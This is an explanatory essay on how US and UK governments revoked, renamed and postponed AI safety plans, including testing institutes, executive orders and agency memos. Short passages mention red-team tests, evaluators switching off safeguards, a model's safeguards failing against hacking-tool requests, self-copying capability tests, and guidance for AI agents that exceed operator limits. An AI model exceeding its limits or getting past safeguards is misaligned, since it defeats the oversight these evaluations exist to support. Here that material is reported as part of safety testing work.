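# Why governments keep rewriting AI safety plans instead of implementing them

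## What implementing a plan means, and the ways of rewriting one

The United States government's office for testing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has had three names in about three years. The government announced it as the AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain in November 2023, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Days earlier, journalists had expected the name in Axios' headline, *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered that the term "artificial intelligence" be replaced with "super intelligence", according to Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*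 (2026). Some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). By late November the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The description on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the same sentence NIST used in June 2025, except for the new name and the replacement of "AI" with "SI".

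AI safety, as governments use the phrase, is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because somebody misuses them (for example, for a cyberattack or a chemical weapon) or because their developers cannot control them. Since 2019 governments have signed orders and joint declarations about it, collected promises from companies, founded institutes and drafted laws. Much of this concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any time. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. A president can issue one, and a later president can cancel it, without a vote in Congress.

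Governments have revoked, renamed, postponed or dropped many of these plans before they took full effect. The complaint that governments rewrite AI safety plans instead of implementing them needs testing, because it claims both that new plans replace old ones early and often and that this happens in place of implementation. The second claim can be false even if the first is true. Officials may have carried out most of a plan before a successor cancelled it, or the successor may have had a good reason to cancel it.

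### From promise to effect

A commitment here is a public promise by a government or company to do a stated thing about AI risk. Implementing it means that a named body with money and authority does that thing. Suppose a government promises pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body examines a model before the public can use it. Seven steps lie between the announcement and any effect on safety.

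1. Promise. A minister states what will happen, to which models, and when.
2. Legal authority. A law lets officials demand access to the model. Failing that, they have to ask for it.
3. Responsible body. One office gets the job, and everyone can tell which.
4. Money and staff. The office hires people who know how to test a model, and pays for the computers they need.
5. Deadline. The government fixes a date after which a missing test counts as a failure.
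6. Action. The testers test a model.
7. Check. Somebody outside the office, such as an auditor or a parliamentary committee, finds out whether the tests took place and whether anyone acted on the results.

Governments often skip a step in a plan and continue to later ones. The American office relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so its second step is weak. It has still reached the sixth step, having assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 2026. A government can also complete every step and achieve nothing if the tests miss the dangers that matter.

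The British writer Lewis Gunn built that last point into a list of ten preconditions for perfect implementation. Hawker's textbook chapter *Policy implementation* sets them out. They include a valid theory of cause and effect, enough time and resources, a single agency that hardly depends on any other, complete agreement on objectives throughout, and perfect obedience to those in authority. Gunn did not think any government could meet them all, and thought some consequences of trying might be unacceptable in a free society. The list is a tool for diagnosing failures. For AI plans, lasting agreement is probably the hardest condition to meet, since the people who must agree change with every election. Funding may not last either, as Hawker points out that some policies start out well funded and then lose their resources to rivals.

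### How easily a successor can undo each instrument

Governments can make a commitment through several instruments, and the choice determines how much work it takes to undo the commitment. The table lists these instruments from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Instrument | What it is | What a successor must do to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | A joint text that governments endorse at a meeting | Nothing formal; ignoring it is enough |
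| Voluntary commitment | A promise with no legal penalty for breaking it | Stop asking for it or, in a company's case, publish a different policy |
| Executive order | A president's written instruction to federal agencies | Sign another order |
| Agency rule | A binding regulation that an agency writes under powers from a statute | In the United States, usually publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that can stand up in court |
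| Statute | A law that a legislature passes | Win a vote in the legislature to change or repeal it |
| Treaty | A binding agreement between states | Give the other parties formal notice, and often wait some months |

This ranking is less clear-cut at the top and bottom than in the middle. A treaty comes last because other states can hold a government to it, and because many countries pass a statute to carry one out. But an American president may find it easier to leave a treaty than to get a statute repealed. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice, without a vote in Congress. At the weak end, a voluntary commitment that suits the company's own interests can outlast several executive orders.

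The ranking also covers only formal cancellation. A legislature can leave a statute in force but give the responsible agency no money, which stops the work at the fourth step without a repeal. Cancelling an order also does not cancel what agencies have already built under it or alongside it. The institute, for example, still existed when Lutnick renamed it, although Trump had already repealed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, as CDO Magazine noted.

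### Five forms of rewriting

Supersession means that a later plan replaces an earlier one. The term covers several quite different events, and a plan can also end without being replaced.

- Revocation is the formal cancellation of an order or rule. Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order is one.
- Renaming gives an existing body or programme a new title, with or without a new task, as when the AI Safety Institute became CAISI.
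- Reissue makes again, in a new document, a promise that an earlier document already contained. In Seoul in May 2024 several AI companies promised outside testing that they had already promised the White House in July 2023.
- Postponement moves the date on which a duty starts, or on which a government is to propose a law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later start for the duties on high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.
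- Lapse is the end of a plan that nobody carried forward, without a decision to cancel it. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act ended this way in January 2025, when the parliamentary session closed with the bill still in committee.

A headline isn't enough to sort a case into one of these categories. Leong reported that in September 2026 technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves. A second voluntary framework is a reissue only if it repeats the earlier promises. If it adds or drops a duty, it is a new plan that uses the same instrument.

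To judge any case, we need to know what exactly the government promised, how much officials had done before the change, and what survived it. People tend to skip the first question, and an Australian example from outside AI shows why it matters. In the 1987 election campaign, the prime minister, Bob Hawke, promised to abolish child poverty within three years. It did not happen, and Hawke later explained that he had misspoken and had meant that no child would need to live in poverty. Hawker observes that he did not name the policies that would deliver even this lesser goal. A single poor child in 1990 breaks the original promise, whereas the revised one holds if enough help was on offer, whether or not every family took it up. "Safe and trustworthy AI" is too vague a promise for anyone to show that a government broke it.

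The American institute does fairly well on these questions. Its job was to test models and help write standards, and under Biden it worked with companies to test new models, according to Axios. The office still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations, now with a stated focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under its third name, it is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it, NIST announced.

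Lutnick and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation read the 2025 renaming in opposite ways. Lutnick presented it as a break, complaining in a statement quoted by CDO Magazine that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. The group welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The office's list of tasks supports the group's reading more than Lutnick's on testing, but he has a point about the office's purpose, because its duties now include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Neither reading settles how much work the office can do, and Axios sensibly treated the resources the administration puts into NIST as a better sign of its priorities than the name.

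### Why plans stall when nobody opposes them

A plan can stall even when nobody opposes it. The best-known argument for this is in *Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, which followed a federal project in Oakland, California. The US Economic Development Administration was to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a company would lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. *The EDA in Oakland*, a review essay (O'Toole, 2011), stresses that conditions were favourable, since Congress had provided the money, local people seemed well disposed and there was little conflict. After several years, almost nothing had happened on the ground. Pressman and Wildavsky found causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", such as the many participants who had to give approvals and the work of maintaining agreements once they were reached.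 They called the underlying difficulty the complexity of joint action.

They backed this with arithmetic. If a project needs *n* independent approvals, each with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Pressman and Wildavsky counted seventy agreements in the Oakland project. If each has a 99% chance, all seventy come through about 49% of the time. At 95% the figure is about 3%, and at 90% it is roughly six in ten thousand. With only fourteen approvals at 95% each, the chance of success is still below half. These odds support part of the book's subtitle, "why it's amazing that federal programs work at all".

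But federal programmes succeed often enough that something must be wrong with the model. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) concludes that the proof depends on its assumptions and computations, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of how implementation happens. The independence assumption is easy to challenge with the model's own numbers. An official who is refused can come back with a better proposal. If each approval with a 90% chance gets a second independent try, its chance rises to 99%, and the project's chance rises from six in ten thousand to nearly one in two. If the seventy approvals are instead bundled into seven packages, each with a 90% chance, the project succeeds about 48% of the time. One agreement can also make the next more likely, since few offices want to be the last holdout.

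So the exact figures deserve little trust, but each additional body whose consent a plan needs can still delay it. AI testing involves many such bodies. CAISI's task list has it coordinating with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, and its access to models depends on the developers' agreement. Such delays would leave many plans unfinished even if no government ever rewrote one, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether delay or rewriting was the cause.

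### How long a plan has

A plan waiting to be implemented also risks being replaced. Suppose the chance of replacement is 3% each month, a figure invented for illustration and not an estimate for any real government. The probability that the plan is still in place after *n* months is then 0.97ⁿ, which is about 69% after 12 months, 48% after 24, and 23% after 48, the length of an American presidential term.

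The risk of a plan being replaced adds to the difficulty of getting it approved. Suppose a plan needs 24 approvals, each 99% likely, and collects them one a month. It has about a 79% chance of getting them all, but only a 48% chance of not being replaced in that time, so the chance of both is about 38%. If officials instead seek the approvals at the same time and finish in six months, the chance of not being replaced rises to 83%, and the chance of both to about 65%. The approvals are no easier to get, but there is less time for somebody to replace the plan.

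The calculation assumes that the monthly risk is constant and that each month is independent of the others. Neither assumption holds in politics, where risk is concentrated around changes of government. For example, again with invented numbers, a plan might face a 1% risk in ordinary months and a 40% risk in month 18, when a new government takes office. Its chance of lasting a year is 89%, compared with 69% above, but its chance of lasting two years is about 48%, the same as before. An official who knows the election date should therefore care a great deal about whether the work ends in month 17 or month 19, a difference that looks small under a constant rate.

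Risk can also change with a plan's age. A body with staff, a budget and companies that rely on it is probably harder to abolish in its third year than in its third month, while a rule that names a particular technology becomes easier to criticise as the technology moves on. The risks to different plans are linked, because a new president can cancel several orders in one afternoon. The calculation also counts every replacement as the end of a plan, so it counts the American institute as having ended twice, although the institute is still testing models.

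## Revoked orders: United States AI policy from 2019 to 2025

Between February 2019 and January 2025, American presidents signed four broad executive orders on AI. Donald Trump signed orders 13859 and 13960 in his first term, and Joe Biden signed order 14110 in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and signed order 14179 three days later. Biden had left Trump's two early orders in force, and they still bound agencies in July 2025, according to *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. As far as outsiders could tell, agencies carried out more of Biden's order than of those two.

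### Two orders that nobody revoked

Safety takes up little of the first order, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Trump told agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority and to make federal data easier for researchers to use. He gave NIST 180 days to write a plan for federal work on technical standards. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agency spending and management, had the same 180 days to send agencies a memo on regulating AI. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to review those powers and tell the budget office how they would follow the memo.

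NIST met its deadline, but the budget office issued its memo, M-21-06, in November 2020, about fifteen months after the due date of 10 August 2019. The delay pushed the deadline for the agencies' own plans to May 2021, four months after Trump left office.

The second order, the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), covers federal agencies' use of AI outside defence and intelligence. Trump set out nine principles, including that agencies should keep their systems accurate, secure and understandable. Every agency had 30 days to name an official responsible for the principles. The council of federal chief information officers had 60 days to settle a format for listing AI uses. Each agency then had 180 days to compile its list and another 120 days to plan how to correct or retire any use that broke the principles. The budget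 office had 180 days to publish a roadmap for the guidance it planned to write.

Trump signed this order on 3 December 2020, 48 days before his term ended, so only the tasks with deadlines of 30 or 45 days fell due while he was president. One required the Office of Personnel Management to list the government's job-rotation programmes within 45 days so that agencies could use them to spread AI skills. The office asked agencies for the data in June 2023, according to GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023).

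Both orders contain the standard clauses that make the work depend on available funds and give nobody a right to enforce it in court. An agency that missed a deadline therefore faced few consequences unless somebody checked whether it had been met.

In 2022, Stanford University researchers assessed each requirement in the two orders and a related statute, the AI in Government Act of 2020, for *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. They also searched more than 200 agencies for the documents that the texts call for, according to *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). From public evidence, they could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 requirements. Nearly half of the agencies they searched had published no list of AI uses. Of the agencies that owed a plan under the 2019 order, 12% had published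 one, a figure repeated in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025).

Some unverified requirements may still have been met, because an agency can do its task without publishing anything. GAO, which could ask agencies for their files, reported better but still poor results a year later. Of 23 agencies, ten had met all the requirements that applied to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. Twenty agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five of the lists were complete and accurate. Two lists included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

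The regulatory plans were missing because the White House science office never told agencies which of them it expected to follow M-21-06. The office disagreed with GAO's recommendation that it send out a list. In 2024 the Departments of Agriculture, the Interior and Homeland Security were still promising their plans for that December, nearly six years after Trump signed the order that led to them. By July 2025 agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations that GAO made in 2023. Nobody had cancelled these duties or campaigned against them, which makes this the kind of failure that Pressman and Wildavsky found in Oakland.

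### What Biden's order required

Order 14110 was far bigger, with 150 requirements by Stanford researchers' count and deadlines ranging from 30 to 540 days. Agencies had to do most of the work. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing and testing advanced models, and the Department of Energy had the same time to plan tools to test whether a model helps with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The budget office had 150 days to tell agencies how to manage the risks of their own AI.

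Biden's order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general models powerful enough to pose a serious risk to security or public health. The reports were to cover training plans, protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm (Federal Register, 2023). Until NIST had written testing guidelines, companies were to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

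The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so the order targeted training runs that would occupy a very large machine for weeks.

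Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Act gave him some legal authority over developers, which the voluntary testing agreements lack. It was debatable whether a law about defence production covered safety reports on commercial software, and companies, lobbyists and members of Congress objected.

The budget office had never published the roadmap that Trump ordered in 2020. When GAO recommended in 2023 that it do so, the office replied that order 14110, with its list of tasks and dates, had superseded that requirement. GAO accepted this in July 2024 and marked the recommendation "Closed – Implemented". The overdue task thus counted as done because the next president had issued a new plan, which was itself revoked six months later.

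### How much agencies did before the revocation

Agencies reported in January 2024 that they had finished every 90-day task, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Nine months later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) claimed that agencies had completed all of the first year's actions, more than a hundred, on schedule.

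Outside checks support most of this, but not all. Stanford HAI could confirm 11 of the 21 requirements that the White House counted as done at 90 days, and 49 of 69 at 180 days. It still praised the government's 90-day reporting for a "level of transparency not seen for prior AI-related EOs". GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined.

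GAO's perfect score should be interpreted carefully, because GAO chose requirements that were due by March 2024, applied across the government and had clear deliverables. All 13 concerned management and hiring, and two required an agency only to "consider" something. GAO also did not mark agencies down for lateness. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for other agencies, had until January 2024 to produce a framework for approving new technologies but issued the final version on 27 June. That contradicts the White House's "on schedule" claim, unless a draft counts.

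In January 2024, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced that her department was using the Defense Production Act to survey companies about new models and their safety data. The White House counted the reporting duty as implemented. Stanford HAI disputed this too and marked it "in progress", which seems the better label. Its reasons were that the department had not disclosed which companies had to report, and that collecting and assessing the reports would never be finished.

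Agencies' management of their own AI use shows how much a high completion rate can mislead. In March 2024 the budget office issued memo M-24-10, which required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish compliance plans. By October, 86% of the largest agencies had filed a plan or a written statement about their AI use, compared with 12% under the 2019 order, according to Stanford HAI. The two figures cover different groups of agencies, but that does not explain so wide a gap. However, in the 42 plans, only 14 agencies mentioned safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and nine described how these worked. Of the publicly named chief AI officers, 89% already held another main job, and 65% of agencies had requested no money specifically for AI.

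Still, by late 2024 it was reasonable to expect the order to have a lasting effect whoever won the election. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) includes a prediction that agencies would have implemented most of it before the next administration took office. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in the article that no winner would gain by discarding the specifications and starting again.

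### The revocation and the reasons for it

Trump revoked the order 448 days after Biden signed it, in a document that also cancelled dozens of Biden's other directives. Some of its deadlines, set at 540 days, were still three months away.

Order 14179 followed on 23 January. In it (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argued that existing policies acted as "barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and the budget office 60 days to revise its two memos on using and buying AI. He also told his advisers to review all agency actions under Biden's order and identify any that hindered the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed.

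The complaint about ideology has some basis, since advancing equity and civil rights was one of the eight principles in Biden's order, and M-24-10 required agencies to look for discrimination in certain systems. Whether such checks are a social agenda or ordinary fairness is a dispute about values that no audit can settle. The complaint about barriers is harder to assess. In December 2025 Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The industry was not paralyzed, as companies released more capable models throughout 2024. But the reporting duty, which would have cost developers most, was not yet a regulation, so its opponents could fairly say that they were acting before the costs arrived. They could also point out that Congress had never voted on it.

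A new president who disagrees with a plan's purpose has a legitimate reason to replace it. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, and voters knew of it. He can be criticized more narrowly for cancelling the whole order before commissioning the review of its parts, so agencies spent months not knowing which of their own documents would stand.

### What survived

Some of the work done under Biden's AI order survived its revocation. NIST published its guidance on the risks of generative AI in July 2024, and the revocation did not withdraw it. The testing institute that Raimondo set up to support the order also survived, under a new name. Agencies must still have a chief AI officer. They must also still publish lists of their AI uses, which a statute now requires in addition to Trump's 2020 order. At eleven agencies, listed uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to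 GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

The White House AI Council, which Biden created to coordinate the work, lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy made-to-order DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Trump told the office in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. That July, in its new action plan, the White House recommended nearly the same rule, that federally funded institutions use suppliers with robust screening.

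The budget office also replaced its memo M-24-10, although the replacement kept much of it. The new memo, M-25-21, came out on 3 April 2025, ten days after the 60-day limit.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Each agency names one within 60 days to coordinate AI use, promote innovation and manage risk | Each agency keeps or names one within 60 days, with more weight on speeding up adoption |
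| Risk categories | Two: "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, with extra duties for the second | One: "high-impact" AI, covering serious effects on either safety or rights |
| Date for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Waivers | The chief AI officer may waive a safeguard in writing if it would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must tell the budget office | The same test and the same report, plus an exemption for limited pilot projects that the officer certifies |

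Under both memos, an agency must test a risky system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and keep a human able to intervene. In the second, the budget office dropped the separate duties to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination and to let people opt out in favour of a human decision, though civil rights remain one item in the impact assessment. Without dates or signatures, the second memo would probably look like a lighter version of the first.

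M-25-21 preserved most of the duties in M-24-10 but postponed them, so the change in dates mattered more than the change in wording. The deadline for agencies to put M-24-10's safeguards in place, or stop using any system that lacked them, fell seven weeks before the change of president. M-25-21 gave agencies another year from April 2025. Late agencies therefore gained sixteen months, while those that had already done the work lost little.

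In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make its surveys of AI developers a regular requirement. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or acquiring very large computing clusters, would have reported their plans for the next six months to the department every quarter. They would then have answered questions about security, ownership of the model weights and red-team results. Public comments closed in October. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order, and his administration did not issue one.

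A second rule, on cloud computing, also never took effect. It would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who train powerful models. Biden had told the department only to propose the rule, which it did on time in January 2024, so the White House was strictly correct to count the task as implemented.

### The plan that replaced it

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a day after the 180 days ran out. It contains more than ninety recommended actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most have no deadline. The plan treats safety mainly as a matter of national security. Agencies are to evaluate frontier models for cyber, chemical and biological risks and to fund research on how models work and how to control them. They are also to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity,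 equity and inclusion from NIST's risk framework. In June 2026 Trump issued an order on the cyber defence of government systems and critical infrastructure, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Checking implementation became harder after the change. Stanford stopped updating its tracker. In 2025, GAO counted 94 current government-wide requirements from statutes, orders and memos, but officials from the budget office and the science office declined to meet its auditors, though the science office sent written comments.

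The limited evidence suggests that agencies are treating the new instructions much as they treated the old ones. Under M-25-22, which replaced the second memo and covers buying AI, agencies are to share what they learn from their purchases. According to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026), GAO found that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration were not ready to do so, and none had a process for collecting the lessons. The General Services Administration runs the repository meant to hold them.

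### How well the complaint fits

Agencies left much of the work required by the 2019 and 2020 orders undone for years, even though nobody rewrote those orders before agencies had the chance to carry them out. Biden's order produced quick results before it was revoked. "Rewritten instead of implemented" therefore describes most of this history poorly. The most likely explanation for the difference is that senior leaders gave Biden's order more attention, setting deadlines for its tasks and publishing the White House's progress. Stanford's researchers also stress senior leadership, though comparing three orders cannot separate its effect from that of the surge in public interest in AI after 2022.

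The complaint that governments rewrite AI safety plans instead of implementing them does fit the reporting duty on developers, the part of Biden's order most directly concerned with frontier models. The Commerce Department's pace mattered as much as the election. The department took more than ten months to propose the reporting rule, and when the comment period closed it had 101 days before the inauguration to read the comments, settle the text and publish it. Had it proposed the rule in the spring, a final version could have been in force by the inauguration, and the new administration would have needed a new rulemaking to remove it. Because the rule was still only a proposal, revoking the order was enough to stop it.

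## Renamed bodies: the AI safety institutes

The American testing office has lasted longer than Biden's order on AI, and officials have since renamed it twice. Ministers in London have renamed its British counterpart three times. Renaming a body takes little effort, so a new name alone is poor evidence of a new task. Better evidence comes from the body's written mandate, budget, staff, access to models before their release, and published work. The mandate deserves the least weight of these, because officials can rewrite it almost as easily as the name.

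### Britain: a taskforce becomes permanent

The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million, and became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Its job was to let the government examine frontier models itself. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early access to their models.

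At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. This time more than the name changed, because the taskforce had been temporary and the institute was meant to last. The government promised to hold its yearly funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it was still needed. It was to test advanced models, do research on AI safety and exchange information with other governments.

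Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said its work would not change, but also that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team on criminal uses of AI, run jointly with the Home Office. Its task did become narrower, though not as narrow as "security" suggests. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the safety problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

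The institute's output supports Kyle's claim of continuity on testing. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which covers two of OpenAI's strongest models and an older one. The testers built an imitation company network with no planted weaknesses and switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Both Astra models found a way through the network. The institute's website still lists the institute as part of the science department, which the government has abolished.

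### The United States: more models, the same money

The American institute started with $10 million, according to EA Crux Project. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute. It also drafted guidance on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. By September 2024, SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, was commenting on the first draft.

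When Lutnick renamed the office in June 2025, it received a new list of six tasks, which SSTI reproduced. The tasks included testing models by agreement with developers, comparing American systems with those of adversaries, and looking for backdoors in foreign systems. The word "safety" does not appear in the list. NIST kept the list almost word for word when the office got its third name.

The office gained more access to AI models under its second name. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) that let the government evaluate models before and after release, and it renegotiated its two agreements from 2024, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies also agreed to supply versions with few or no guardrails, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. This matters because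 testers who get only the public version may learn how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but not what it could do if someone got past the refusals.

The office's budget has not grown with its work. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the office gets $10 million a year (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026). That is the amount it started with, and about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The office has also lost staff, and since July, when its second director of the year left, the head of NIST has run it as acting director.

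### June 2026: a new task without a new name

The American office changed most between two renamings. In his 2 June 2026 order on AI and security, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The NSA decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, and developers submit those voluntarily before release, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The NSA's director also decides when developers and researchers may see the results.

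This did not contradict the testing office's mandate, which covers only unclassified evaluations. But a week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining the office in, and soon there were reports that officials had ordered it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

If there was an order to stop, it did not take full effect at once. After those reports, the office published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. On 23 July, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the British institute of a model from Moonshot AI. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop tools for breaking into computers. Both models are Chinese, as is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the office assessed in the spring.

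The office has stopped publishing its test results but still publishes guidance, including on how others should test. The AP's statement in November that it had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad. In October it issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent exceeds its operator's limits without being told to. They include restricting an agent's network access, preparing ways to shut it down quickly and notifying the government after an incident. The draft guidance on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), followed on 24 November.

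Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had recently asked the office to report informally to an office within the White House. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others expect that closeness to the president could bring the office attention and money. Both could happen, and published results would be the easiest way to tell whether the critics are right.

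### What Congress asked

The AP dated Congress's questions to August, but Republican senator Ted Budd had written to the White House on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked it to let the AI office keep working alongside the NSA and publish its research as far as possible. He argued that openness helps American researchers, and that the AI office's published findings on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

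In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Senator Schiff's office (2026) posted the letter, which went to six officials, including Lutnick and the White House chief of staff.

Ten days later, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick the most specific questions (Khanna, 2026). He asked him to justify three reported actions: the removal of two directors, the deletion of documents about the testing agreements, and the block on publishing assessments. He also asked whether the office would test Chinese models for propaganda. Under Trump's action plan of July 2025, the office was supposed to do so and publish the results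 "as appropriate", but its latest assessments reportedly left out propaganda. Khanna set a deadline of 1 September.

Officials can answer such letters privately, and members of Congress don't have to publish the replies. The administration has disclosed little publicly. In September, its lawyers agreed to give records on the voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, but the White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

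### British access and American permission

Britain's institute has more money and publishes more, but the models it most needs to test belong to American companies. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had done so. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until American officials had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which draws on reporting by *Politico*. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and called it standing policy.

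The hold lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presented the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that early access would continue, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

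The British body kept its name, mandate, budget and staff throughout, but still nearly lost the function that made it unusual. Its access depends on voluntary agreements, so a request from a third party was enough to interrupt it. The American office has the same weak legal authority, but no foreign government is in a position to ask American companies to avoid it.

### "Super intelligence"

Trump has complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, according to *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). He tried out "supreme intelligence" in December 2025, polled his followers on alternatives in September 2026 and announced "super intelligence" at the United Nations three days later. On 29 September he signed order 14434, telling the executive branch not to acknowledge the old term. The order applies "to the maximum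 extent permitted by law".

Agencies complied faster than they had with any of the safety orders. By the next day, NIST had retitled its main page on AI *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). NASA is revising its communications too, and has retitled a 2024 explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). A new White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, lists programmes that began under the old term, such as the Genesis Mission for scientific research, as "SI" programmes. Agencies were probably quick because replacing a word needs no new money, expertise or agreement from companies.

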